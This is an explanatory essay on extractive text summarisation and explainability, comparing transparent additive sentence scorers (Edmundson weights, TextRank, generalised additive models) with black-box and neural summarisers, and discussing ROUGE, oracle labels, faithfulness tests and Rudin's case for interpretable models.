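# Transparent and black-box text summarisation: what can be learned from seeing why a sentence was selected

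## How summarisers choose sentences, and what it means to inspect the choice

Automatic text summarisation uses a computer program to make a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. An *extractive summariser* copies whole sentences from the source. An *abstractive summariser* writes the summary in new words, as language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally do.

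A summary leaves out most of its source, so someone who reads one page in place of a forty-page inquiry report relies on a program's selection, and may reasonably want to know how the program made it. With a *transparent summariser*, a person can read and follow the actual rule for choosing sentences. With a *black-box summariser*, they can't, either because the owner withholds the rule or because it involves too much arithmetic for anyone to follow. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability Meets Text Summarization*, surveyed the research on explaining summarisers and found that most of it dealt with abstractive systems, which are the most opaque. But it is easier to see how a program chooses sentences in extractive systems.

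### Representing, scoring, selecting

An extractive summariser works in three steps. It first represents each sentence as numbers. These may be a few named features (position in the document, length, number of words shared with the title) or a vector, which is a list of several hundred unnamed numbers from a neural network. It then scores every sentence. Finally, it selects a set of sentences that fits the length limit.

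Selecting is more than taking the top of the list, since two high-scoring sentences may report the same fact. A common way to write the problem down is to look for the set of sentences $A$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i \in A} f(s_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i<j;\; i,j \in A} \text{sim}(s_i, s_j) \qquad \text{with total length} \le L,$$

where $f(s_i)$ is the score of sentence $s_i$, $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two sentences are, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for repetition and $L$ is the length limit. A sentence can therefore miss the summary because its score is low, because it resembles a sentence already in the set, or because it is too long for the space that remains. An explanation that shows only the scores will be wrong about the last two cases.

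Some steps can also be easier to understand than others. If a program adds up five numbers for each sentence, anyone can check the addition, but they learn rather little from it if a neural network supplied the numbers.

A language model produces the summary word by word, and the same computation determines both what to mention and how to phrase it. It leaves no list of sentence scores that a developer could inspect.

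### How word overlap came to define importance

For two decades, developers have usually judged summaries with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. If $c$ words match, the reference has $r$ words and the summary has $k$ words, then recall is $c/r$, precision is $c/k$, and the commonly reported F1 score combines them as $2c/(r+k)$, multiplied by 100.

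Developers usually compare a new system's ROUGE score with that of the *lead baseline*, the summary made by copying the first few sentences of the document. This baseline is about as transparent as a summariser can be, since it selects sentences only by their position. It is also hard to beat on news, because reporters put the main facts at the top.

ROUGE also has a less noticed use in training extractive models, which need examples with each source sentence labelled "in" or "out". The human summaries in the big datasets are mostly rewritten, so developers can't tell from them which sentences the writers would have copied. Developers instead use *oracle labels*, which mark the source sentences that best match the human summary. A typical procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the sentence that raises the ROUGE score most, until no sentence raises it further. Dhaini and colleagues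 describe an example from fact-checking, in which Atanasova and colleagues trained a model in 2020 to extract the sentences most similar to a human-written justification, as measured by ROUGE-2.

An oracle label can go to the wrong sentence. Suppose the human summary reads "The council voted to close the library." The source reports this decision in the sentence "Members approved shutting the branch on Mill Street", but it also contains "The council voted to close the road outside the library", which reports a different decision. The first sentence shares one word with the summary and gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 13. The second shares seven and gets 82, so it receives the oracle label.

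So before anyone trains a model, the label has already defined an important sentence as one whose words recur in one particular person's summary. Researchers call the importance assigned to a piece of content its *salience*, and here salience means overlap with that summary. Even a perfect explanation of the trained model can only show how it imitates this standard, not whether the standard is any good. ROUGE is also the most common test of the finished system (11 of the 17 papers that Dhaini and colleagues reviewed used it), so a model that has learned to select for overlap will tend to score well.

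### Where from, why this, why not that

Explaining a summary can mean saying where a statement came from, why the system chose it, or why the system left something else out. People often mistake one of these explanations for another.

The question of origin is the easiest to answer. It can be answered with a *source link*, which points from a summary statement to the passage that supports it. To test whether a link is good, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement $s$ attributable to a passage $P$ if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to $P$, $s$". The hearer may do some reasoning. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, even if it doesn't give his age. The test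 doesn't assess whether the passage is true or explain why the system made this statement and not another. Two passages may support a statement equally well. A language model may also have produced the statement from what it learned in training, in which case the passage is still good evidence for the statement but played no part in producing it.

Extractive summaries make the gap obvious. Their sentences are copies, so the origin of each one is known exactly, and a reader can still have no idea why the program picked the ninth sentence over the tenth. Answering that takes either a readable rule or an *attribution score*, a number saying how much a part of the source influenced the output. (The word "attribution" is unfortunate here. Rashkin and colleagues use it for support, while the people who compute attribution scores use it for influence.)

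Omission is the hardest of the three to check, because a reader can look up a false statement but may see no sign that a fact is missing. It is also common. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) found that at least 70% of the conversation summaries written by neural models of the time left out key information, even when the models were pre-trained. The figure was nearly 90% for two of the datasets, including one of meeting transcripts. The missing material came from all parts of the conversations, so a simple pattern such as ignoring the end would not explain it. Those models are old now, and the percentages are a poor guide to how often current ones omit key information.

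Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to get round this in November 2026 by working from the source side. They take a fact in the source, say that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, and change it to nearly two thirds. They leave the summary as it is and ask how probable a language model finds that same summary before and after the change. The measure of probability is the average log-probability per word (strictly, per token, a word or piece of a word):

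$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t}),$$

where $X$ is the source, $S$ the summary, $T$ its length and $s_{<t}$ the part of the summary before token $t$. If the summary mentions the three quarters, $\ell$ should fall when the source starts to say two thirds. If the summary omits the fact, $\ell$ should hardly move.

On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen omitting summary as more suspect than a randomly chosen complete one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method that used only the text reached 0.64. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewording the fact without changing its meaning, their method's AUROC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the signal seems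 to come from wording.

Even a perfect version would only detect the omission of a fact that someone had already named, and it would not explain why the fact was left out. This experiment had no such reasons to find, because no summariser chose what to omit. The incomplete summaries were human-written references from which a rule had removed the fact.

*Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models* (Panawenna, 2025) tries to explain why a summary leaves content out. The method computes attribution scores for the source and selects sentences that score low but contain key phrases of the document. It then gives these sentences, the source and the summary to a second language model, which is asked to explain what was left out and why. Medical professionals rated the explanations for five research articles at an average of 3.17 out of 5, against 3.16 for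 explanations from the same language model without the attribution scores. On whether the explanation helped them decide to go back to the full article, the scores were 3.37 and 3.26. Both differences are tiny. More fundamentally, a low attribution score shows only that a sentence had little influence on the summary. The explanation of why comes from a second model that took no part in writing the summary, so it is an educated guess.

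Which question matters depends on who is asking. Dhaini and colleagues distinguish the end user, who wants an output explained, from the developer, who wants to debug the system. A reader mostly needs to know where a statement came from, because that is enough to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reports a user study on AI-supported fact-checking in which people generally treated the underlying evidence as more reliable than the explanation beside it, and the same is probably true of summaries. But a reader who will never open the source also needs to know what the summary left out, and source links don't help with that.

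A developer needs to know why a summariser chose particular sentences. If it keeps picking opening sentences, the fix depends on whether position, vocabulary or the training labels are responsible. An auditor, who judges the system's behaviour from outside the development team, is usually most concerned with what it omits across many summaries. One missing sentence about side effects may be an accident, but the same omission in three hundred of a thousand summaries would be a finding, and the auditor could establish it without knowing how the system selects sentences. The auditor does need to know how when explaining what caused the pattern or judging whether it will recur.

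### Kinds of explanation

If a summariser's selection rule is readable, the rule itself explains why a sentence was chosen. Otherwise, a separate procedure has to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which accounts for the choice after it has been made. LIME, one of the best-known of these procedures, repeatedly removes words from the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. That model is readable, but it may not match the black box.

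A system designed to be interpretable still needs such checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, the set of weights with which a neural network combines information from different parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output. The same caution applies to the survey by Dhaini and colleagues, who sort 19 explanation methods into ten "self-explaining" and nine post-hoc ones. Their self-explaining group includes attention as well as decision trees, so it is much broader than the group of systems whose rule a person can follow.

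Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular sentence is in a summary, while a global explanation covers the system's behaviour over all inputs. Of the 19 methods, 17 were local and two were global. Local explanations suit a reader with a single summary, but they suit auditors badly because someone must still work out a general rule from many separate cases.

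The most important distinction is between a *faithful explanation*, which matches how the system actually reached its output, and a *plausible explanation*, which people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the system reached its answer. Users' approval and improved performance therefore don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone able to do so would already understand the model and need no explanation.

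That is perhaps too strict for a small transparent summariser, where a person can compare an explanation with the rule. It seems right for a neural network, but it creates a problem for developers because different explanation procedures give different answers. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied four procedures to the same model's one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and compared how they ranked the source sentences by influence. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, attention's agreement was 0.64 with DeepLIFT, which traces differences in the output back through the network, and 0.10 with LIME.

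Aswani and Shetty then cut the articles into segments, explained each segment separately, and found that the methods shared more of their top-ranked sentences. Some of that gain must come from the segments being short, since any two lists of four sentences from a six-sentence segment have at least two in common. The rank correlations did not improve, and the correlation between attention and DeepLIFT on the BBC articles fell to 0.43. Even closer agreement would not show which method is right, because two methods can make the same mistake.

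### Testing an explanation by removing text

What can be done is to treat an explanation as a prediction. If an explanation cites certain words as the basis for an output, then removing them should change the output, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two measures for classifiers, systems that assign an input to one of several categories. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen category $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation cites. Then

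$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the cited words. Comprehensiveness is how far the output changes when the cited evidence is gone, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the cited evidence remains, so, despite the name, a *low* value is good. Suppose a model calls a film review positive with probability 0.90. Without the cited words the probability is 0.35, and with nothing but the cited words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05, which is about what one would hope for.

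DeYoung and colleagues also ran both tests with randomly chosen words. The comparison is essential, since removing almost any text does some damage. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention scored 0.036 for comprehensiveness, random words 0.029 and LIME 0.213. But when the yardstick was agreement with the evidence that people had marked, attention came out ahead of LIME, 0.244 to 0.208. The explanation that looked better to humans was hardly better than chance at picking out what the model depended on. (LIME does have a home advantage here, since it finds its words by removing text and the test then removes text.)

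A summary is not a category with one probability attached, so the formulas need adapting. One way is to hold the summary fixed and use the same average log-probability $\ell$ as Karkehabadi and colleagues. With $R$ for the cited source sentences,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X \setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid R)$$

Another way is to let the system write a new summary from the altered source and compare the two texts. This shows what a user would have received, but someone has to decide how different two summaries must be before the difference counts. Keeping the old summary fixed instead measures how much support it has lost, and requires access to the model's probabilities.

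Both versions are forms of *ablation*, which means removing part of an input or a model to see what changes. In 2026, Sun still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common tests for highlighted text, but notes that a text with parts removed may be unlike anything the model normally receives, and that removing them may take away context that the remaining text depends on. Repetition causes a further problem in summarisation. If an article reports the death toll twice and the explanation cites one of the two sentences, deleting that sentence may change nothing, and the correct explanation would then score badly.

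Deleting the selected sentence doesn't show why an extractive summariser chose it, because the program can't copy a missing sentence and the summary will always change. It is more informative to keep the sentence and remove the reason given for choosing it, for example by moving the sentence away from the top of the article.

The results are therefore best read as matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and that it is more useful to know how often it fails and on what kind of text.

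### How little had been tested

By 2024, then, researchers had definitions, warnings and at least two usable measures. The survey by Dhaini and colleagues shows how seldom they had applied any of them to summarisers. Of the 17 papers on explaining summarisation, most offered no evaluation of the explanations or only an informal look at them. Some papers judged the explanations by whether the summaries got better, which is a test of the summaries. Two had people evaluate the explanations: a study of legal editors, with two experts, and a study of systems that build each summary sentence by explicit steps, with three. (The survey also counts seven papers with human evaluation, but there the humans were judging summaries.)

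The search required "text summarization" together with a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" in the title, abstract or keywords, so the count would have missed work that examines a summariser but uses other terms. Still, five experts across a whole literature is very few, and the papers reviewed give little support for the survey's claim that feature attributions are among the most reliable ways to understand a black box.

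Dhaini and colleagues found only one dataset in which people had marked the right explanation for each summary, made from meeting summaries, and they call for more. Such data would be useful for training and for judging source links. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, however, it would measure plausibility, because people can't see which sentences led to a summary and can mark only those that ought to have.

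No later survey seems to have repeated the count for summarisation. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, review explanation methods for language models in general and sort them by model architecture. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, review summarisation, emphasising benchmarks, models and evaluation since the arrival of large language models. In 2025, Panawenna looked for a standard measure of explanation quality for summaries, found none, and instead used ROUGE and a similar score designed for judging generated text.

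## Scores that add up: from Edmundson's weights to generalised additive models

A sum is the easiest scoring rule to inspect. If a program gives each sentence points for its position and vocabulary, then uses the total to decide whether to include it in the summary, the list of points is the reason for the choice. Developers have built extractive summarisers this way since the 1960s, at first with points set by hand and later with points learned from data.

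### Edmundson's four weights

The classic version is H. P. Edmundson's, from 1969. Earlier work had concentrated on one clue, the presence of words that occur often in the document. *New Methods in Automatic Extracting* keeps these "key" words and adds cue words, words from the title and headings, and the location of the sentence. Ahonen-Myka (2006), in *Processing of large document collections*, writes the weight of a sentence $U$ as

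$$\text{Weight}(U) = \alpha\,\text{Location}(U) + \beta\,\text{Cue}(U) + \gamma\,\text{Key}(U) + \delta\,\text{Title}(U),$$

where the Greek letters set how much each clue counts. A cue word such as "significant" raises the score, and one such as "hardly" or "impossible" lowers it. According to Stevens, in *Automatic Indexing*, the cue words come from a dictionary for the whole collection, and the title words from the document at hand.

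Edmundson drew up a protocol for making extracts by hand, applied it to 400 technical documents and adjusted the weights manually. Das and Martins (2007), in *A Survey on Automatic Text Summarization*, report that about 44% of the automatic extracts matched the manual ones. Location was the most useful single clue and key words were the least useful. The best combination was cue words, title words and location, so the extractor did better without key words, which earlier programs had relied on. Because the score is a sum, testing the effect of key words only requires setting $\gamma$ to zero, running the program again and comparing the results.

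The formula does not justify the choice of weights, though. Hahn and Mani (2000), in *The Challenges of Automatic Summarization*, found that most extraction systems still used this kind of formula thirty years later, and that people tended to choose the weights ad hoc because each clue's usefulness varies between kinds of text.

In 1995 Kupiec, Pedersen and Chen replaced the hand-setting with counting. They took 188 technical articles with abstracts by professional writers, matched the abstract sentences to sentences in the articles, and counted how often each feature value occurred in the matched sentences and in the text as a whole. If one treats the features $F_1, \dots, F_k$ as independent, the probability that sentence $s$ belongs in the summary $S$ is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

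$$\log P(s \in S \mid F_1, \dots, F_k) = \log P(s \in S) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log \frac{P(F_j \mid s \in S)}{P(F_j)}.$$

A feature value that is twice as common among summary sentences as among all sentences adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the score of any sentence that has it. The score is still a sum of points, as in Edmundson's method, but now anyone can check where the points come from. Ahonen-Myka reports that the program found 42% of the sentences that the abstracts had drawn on, and 44% when it used only three features: place in the paragraph, stock phrases and sentence length. Taking sentences from the beginning of the article found 24%.

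For news, by contrast, Das and Martins note that even the best systems in the public evaluations of 2001 and 2002 failed to beat the lead baseline by a statistically significant margin.

### TextRank: a public procedure without separate reasons

A rule can be short and public and still give no separate reason for each sentence. TextRank, from 2004, is a good example. Mihalcea and Tarau, in *TextRank*, treat the sentences of a document as points in a network and link any two that share words. The strength of the link between sentences $S_i$ and $S_j$ is

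$$w_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of words in both } S_i \text{ and } S_j}{\log |S_i| + \log |S_j|},$$

where $|S_i|$ is the number of words in $S_i$. The division keeps long sentences from gaining an advantage. The score of sentence $i$ is then

$$WS(i) = (1-d) + d \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_{k \neq j} w_{jk}}\, WS(j), \qquad d = 0.85.$$

Each sentence passes its score to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links, so a sentence scores highly if its neighbours do. Because the neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours, the program starts from arbitrary scores and repeats the calculation until they stop changing.

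In Mihalcea and Tarau's worked example, an article about Hurricane Gilbert, the sentence scores run from 0.15 to 1.83. The lowest score is $1-d$, which a sentence gets if it shares no words with any other. One of the four selected sentences gives the storm's position at 2 a.m. Its number of links alone would not have made it look important, but it was selected because of which sentences it was linked to.

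This makes a single score hard to explain. In an invented example with three sentences, B shares words with both A and C, A and C share none, and both links are equally strong. B scores 1.46, and A and C score 0.77 each. An editor then adds a sentence D, which shares words only with A, with a link of the same strength. A rises to 1.30 and B falls to 1.30. B's text and links have not changed, but its score falls because A now divides its own score between B and D.

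Anyone can repeat that calculation, so TextRank is not a black box. But a sentence's score depends on the whole network, so any shorter explanation of why it was selected leaves out part of the cause. On 567 news articles, TextRank scored 47.1 on ROUGE-1, against 46.0 for the lead baseline and 48.1 for the best of the 15 systems in the 2002 evaluation. It also needs no human summaries for training, so it avoids the faults of oracle labels.

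### Curves in place of weights

A weighted sum has the opposite trouble. It is easy to read but rigid, because a single weight on a number such as position amounts to a straight line, on which every step further into the document has the same effect. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve and still adds up the results. da Silva, Papa and da Costa (2022), in *Extractive Text Summarization Using Generalized Additive Models with Interactions for Sentence Selection*, trained two models of this kind, the Explainable Boosting Machine and GAMI-Net, to pick sentences. They describe each sentence by six numbers:

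| Feature | How it is computed |
|---|---|
| $x_1$: distinctive word pairs | for each pair $b$ of adjacent words, its count in the document times $\log(n/n_b)$; summed over the sentence and divided by the highest such sum in the document |
| $x_2$: position | the sentence's place in the document divided by $n$ |
| $x_3$: length | number of terms divided by the number in the longest sentence |
| $x_4$: proper nouns | their share of the sentence's terms |
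| $x_5$: numbers | their share of the sentence's terms |
| $x_6$: similarity | summed similarity to the other sentences, divided by the highest such sum in the document |

Here $n$ is the number of sentences in the document and $n_b$ the number that contain the pair $b$. Three of the features ($x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_6$) compare the sentence with the rest of the document, so an edit elsewhere can still change its score, as in TextRank. Unlike in TextRank, the edit affects the score only through the values of these features, which one can look up.

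If $p$ is the probability that a sentence belongs in the summary, the model is

$$g(p) = \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in K} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_i$ is the curve for one feature. $K$ is a small set of feature pairs whose joint effect gets its own term. For example, numbers may matter more near the top of an article than at the bottom. For a yes-or-no decision, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the contributions add up to a total $t$, and the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

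The Explainable Boosting Machine learns a curve for each feature by cycling through the features many times. At each step, the training program fits small decision trees to the model's remaining error, using only that feature, and adds the result to the feature's curve. After finishing these curves, it ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could remove and fits terms for a fixed number of the highest-ranked pairs.

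GAMI-Net uses a small neural network for each curve. Training first fits the single-feature networks and discards those that contribute almost nothing. It then does the same for pairs, keeping a pair only if at least one of its features was kept in the first step, and finally tunes all the remaining networks together. The model can still count as transparent because each network takes in one number, or two for a pair, and gives out one. A plot therefore shows everything the network does, without the reader having to follow the arithmetic inside.

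The height of a curve at a sentence's value on the horizontal axis shows how the feature affects that sentence's score for inclusion in the summary. A positive height raises the score, a negative height lowers it, and a flat line means that the feature makes no difference over that range.

The small details of a curve deserve less trust than its overall shape. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, trained several additive models on the same census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. The curves for age had a similar overall shape, but the Explainable Boosting Machine's rose and fell in sharp steps, because that model is built from trees, while GAMI-Net's was smooth. Each curve describes its own model exactly, but a jump at one particular age may be due more to the trees than to a real difference in incomes.

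Features can also overlap. The word-pair score $x_1$ is a sum over the sentence and is not divided by the sentence's length, so long sentences tend to score high on it. Part of the effect of length can then appear in the word-pair curve. Someone who looked only at the length curve and found it nearly flat could wrongly conclude that length does not affect a sentence's total score.

### Two sentences, worked through

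Suppose a news article has 20 sentences and the summary has room for one more. All the numbers below are invented. Sentence A, the second in the article, reads "The council met on Tuesday evening to settle next year's budget." Sentence B, the fourteenth, reads "The budget closes six of the town's nine libraries and cuts 140 jobs." The curves give these contributions, in log-odds:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
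| Constant (the same for every sentence) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Distinctive word pairs | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| Position | +0.90 | −0.50 |
| Length | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Proper nouns | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Numbers | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Similarity to other sentences | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| Position and similarity together | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Total** | **+0.90** | **+0.40** |
| **Probability** | **0.71** | **0.60** |

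The program picks A, which most readers would find duller than B. In the table, B leads by 1.05 on the five features other than position, but position gives A an advantage of 1.40 and the pair term another 0.15, so A wins by 0.50.

The table also shows that B would need more than 0.50 extra to reverse the choice. Suppose the position curve is at +0.40 for the fourth sentence of twenty, and the pair term there is +0.05. If the reporter had put B fourth, leaving A's place and score unchanged, B's total would be 1.40 and its probability 0.80, and the program would have picked it. This prediction about the real system follows from the rule itself, and anyone can test it by editing the article. LIME would have to estimate the same result from many altered copies of the text.

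Far more sentences stay out of a summary than go in, so da Silva and colleagues randomly dropped many of the "out" sentences from their training sample, which makes the model's probabilities too high. If one sentence in ten belongs in the summary and the sample holds equal numbers of both kinds, the odds are nine times too high, and A's 0.71 corresponds to about 0.21. Correcting for this lowers every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but a product that showed readers "71% important" would mislead them.

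### What the curves showed

da Silva and colleagues trained the models separately on CNN and Daily Mail news stories, with the sites' own highlights as reference summaries, and on scientific papers from PubMed, with the abstracts as references. Similarity to other sentences, distinctive word pairs and position generally mattered most. For news, the position curves of both models were highest at the start of the article and stayed low at the end. For papers they favoured both ends, presumably because introductions and conclusions repeat much of what is in the abstract.

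A developer thinking of running the news model on scientific papers can see from one plot that it will tend to pass over the conclusions. Neural extractors had also learned to favour opening sentences, but researchers had to run experiments to find this out.

The study plotted the curves but did not test whether they help anyone fix a summariser or help readers judge a summary. The scores don't need the faithfulness test that a post-hoc explanation needs, because the model is the sum of those scores. But the overlap between length and word pairs suggests that people could easily misread the sum.

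### What the additive form cost

To find out how much the restriction to readable curves lowers ROUGE-1 scores, da Silva and colleagues gave the same six features to models without it. Random forests and XGBoost are hard to follow because they combine many decision trees that can mix all the features freely. Logistic regression, at the other extreme, has one weight per feature. The ROUGE-1 scores for the models on six features are averages over ten runs, while the figures for the neural systems and ExDoS come from earlier publications.

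| System | News | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead baseline | 40.12 | 37.38 |
| Logistic regression, six features | 38.51 | 38.07 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, six features | 39.48 | 39.86 |
| GAMI-Net, six features | 39.52 | 39.78 |
| Random forest, six features | 39.46 | 40.16 |
| XGBoost, six features | 39.58 | 40.16 |
| ExDoS | 42.1 | – |
| MatchSum (neural) | 44.41 | – |
| Best neural extractor on papers | – | 45.39 |
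| Oracle labels | 56.09 | 55.37 |

With the same features, transparent models scored only slightly lower than black-box ones, by at most 0.10 points on news and 0.38 on papers. Replacing straight lines with curves made a bigger difference, raising scores by about one point on news and nearly two on papers. The larger gain on papers makes sense because a straight line for position can't give high scores to sentences at both ends of a document, although the study did not test that feature on its own.

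The gap to the neural systems is about five points on each dataset, and hardly any of it comes from the additive form, since XGBoost is almost as far behind. The likelier cause is the six features, none of which records what a sentence means. "The mayor resigned" and "The mayor yawned" would get the same six numbers in the same place in an article, provided neither verb occurs elsewhere in it, so any model using only those numbers would score them the same.

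MatchSum also has the advantage of comparing whole candidate summaries. The additive models score sentences one at a time, which da Silva and colleagues call a key limitation. Nothing therefore prevents these models from selecting sentences that repeat each other, and the similarity feature can make repetition worse because near-copies raise each other's values. The effect on ROUGE is unclear but probably small, since the best neural extractor on papers improved only from 45.18 to 45.39 when its developers added a step to reduce repetition. The additive models could include such a step too, and it would be as readable as the rest of the model.

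Scoring sentences one at a time can also separate sentences that belong together. Hahn and Mani give the example of a text that says Bill Dixon joined Procter & Gamble in 1994 and then that "he" became vice president of "the company" in 1996. If an extract includes only the second sentence, the reader can't tell who "he" is or which company is meant. The contributions to that sentence's score would all be correct, but they wouldn't reveal this problem.

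On news, the lead baseline, which copies the first three sentences, scored 40.12 and beat every six-feature model, transparent or opaque. The additive models could have reproduced this baseline with a falling curve for position and flat lines for the other features. They didn't, because they were trained to match the oracle labels one sentence at a time, which is evidently not the same as achieving a high ROUGE score for the finished summary.

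ExDoS did beat the baseline, and da Silva and colleagues rate its interpretability as high. It sorts sentences into clusters and learns a separate set of feature weights for each, adjusting them so that similar sentences move closer together and a classifier inside each cluster makes fewer errors. *Towards Personalized and Human-in-the-Loop Document Summarization* (2021) presents the weights as a measure of how much each feature contributes to forming a cluster. They don't show how much each feature contributes to one sentence's score. A user could learn that position matters a lot in some cluster and still have no sum that explains why the ninth sentence ranked above the tenth. ExDoS is therefore only partly transparent on the definition used here, which may partly explain the 2.6-point gap between it and GAMI-Net.

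### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

These results bear on a wider dispute over whether to explain black-box models or replace them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making serious decisions should use models that are interpretable in the first place. She writes that explaining black boxes is "likely to perpetuate bad practices" and can do great harm in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

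The argument needs two premises. One is that a post-hoc explanation may not match the model, and the user can't tell where it goes wrong. Zschech and colleagues make the same complaint about LIME and similar methods, and add that checking such explanations on known cases does not show how the model will behave under new conditions. The other is that the black box is little or no more accurate than an interpretable model. If it were much more accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept a doubtful explanation in exchange. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision, and that most people never try to build the interpretable alternative.

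When models start from the same named features, the evidence supports Rudin, because the interpretable ones usually perform almost as well. A developer who chose XGBoost over GAMI-Net for summarising news would gain 0.06 ROUGE points and lose a readable rule. Zschech and colleagues found much the same outside summarisation when they compared five additive models with six standard ones on twelve tabular datasets. On the classification tasks, the best black box never led the best interpretable model by more than 0.012 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. They report a gap of 0.019 for predicting numerical quantities, but this made the interpretable model's error nearly 50% higher (0.060 against 0.041).

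The second premise looks weaker against neural extractors, because five ROUGE points is a large gap on these datasets. A defender of Rudin's view could answer that nobody has tried very hard to close it. Da Silva and colleagues call their study preliminary, and their six shallow features could be improved on by adding named features that capture more of the meaning, such as whether a sentence reports a decision, a death or a cost.

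This reply is fair, but neural systems represent meaning as vectors, and a reader learns nothing from a sum over unnamed numbers, even with a curve for each. A neural network could supply named features instead, for example by judging whether a sentence reports a decision, but that judgement would be just as opaque. Many of the inputs in a medical or criminal record already have names, such as age or the number of previous arrests, whereas for text somebody has to create the named features, and most of the selection may happen at that step.

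Another reply is that ROUGE exaggerates the loss. Hahn and Mani note that people rarely agree on which sentences a summary should include, so losing five points of overlap with one person's summary may not matter to anyone else. They also describe a large US government trial in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. With summaries that left out 77 to 90 percent of the text, people took little more than half the time they needed with the full texts, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. All 16 summarisers in the trial used simple methods, with no attempt to understand the text. But a summary doesn't have to be very good to show whether a document is worth opening, so we can infer little from the trial about a doctor who reads the summary and never opens the record.

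Rudin's argument is about users like that doctor, but it supports less here than it may seem to. Suppose a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy. With an additive model, the hospital could find the reason within a minute, perhaps that the sentence was short and came in the middle of the notes, and could predict which other records have the same fault. This is an advantage over a black box that comes with a plausible explanation. But when the summary is used, the patient is no safer than with a neural extractor that left out the same sentence, and a neural extractor might have kept it. Whether to accept more omissions in exchange for understanding them depends on how quickly someone will act on what they find. ROUGE scores can't settle this, because they measure a missing allergy only as a few missing words.

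Rudin's argument seems right for opaque scorers that use the same simple features, but unproven for systems that represent meaning. An additive sentence scorer also can't readily replace a language model, because it can only copy sentences from the source text.

### A readable scorer in front of a language model?

One way round this is to let a simple scorer choose the sentences and a neural model rewrite them. *Semantic-Aware Hybrid Text Summarization Using Supervised Sentence Scoring and Redundancy Control*, published by Belila, Kholladi and colleagues in September 2026, describes such a system. Its scorer predicts a sentence's importance from distinctive words, named entities, position, similarity to the whole document, and a measure called Word Mover's Distance. This is the smallest total distance that the words of one text would have to move to become the words of another, in a space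 where words with similar meanings lie close together. To avoid repetition, the system adds a sentence only if it is far enough, by the same measure, from every sentence already chosen. BART, a neural model from 2019, then rewrites the selection as a summary.

Belila and colleagues call the scorer interpretable, and its inputs do have names, but it is a gradient boosting regressor, which adds up decision trees that can each mix several features. It therefore has no separate curve showing how each feature affects the score. It belongs to the same family as XGBoost, whose interpretability da Silva and colleagues rated as low. An Explainable Boosting Machine could have replaced it and, judging by the 2022 results, would have performed almost as well.

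There are also signs that the scorer learned little. Belila and colleagues report a negative training score, which they take as evidence of weak features or poor settings. If the score is $R^2$, the default in the software they used, the model did worse than predicting the average importance for every sentence. The score may instead be a negated error, as some tools report it, in which case a negative value would not indicate a poor fit. On 100 news articles, the whole system scored 41.53 on ROUGE-1. The comparison includes no lead baseline, and the results give no figures for the ablations mentioned in the abstract, so it is hard to say how much of the score came from sentence selection and how much from BART.

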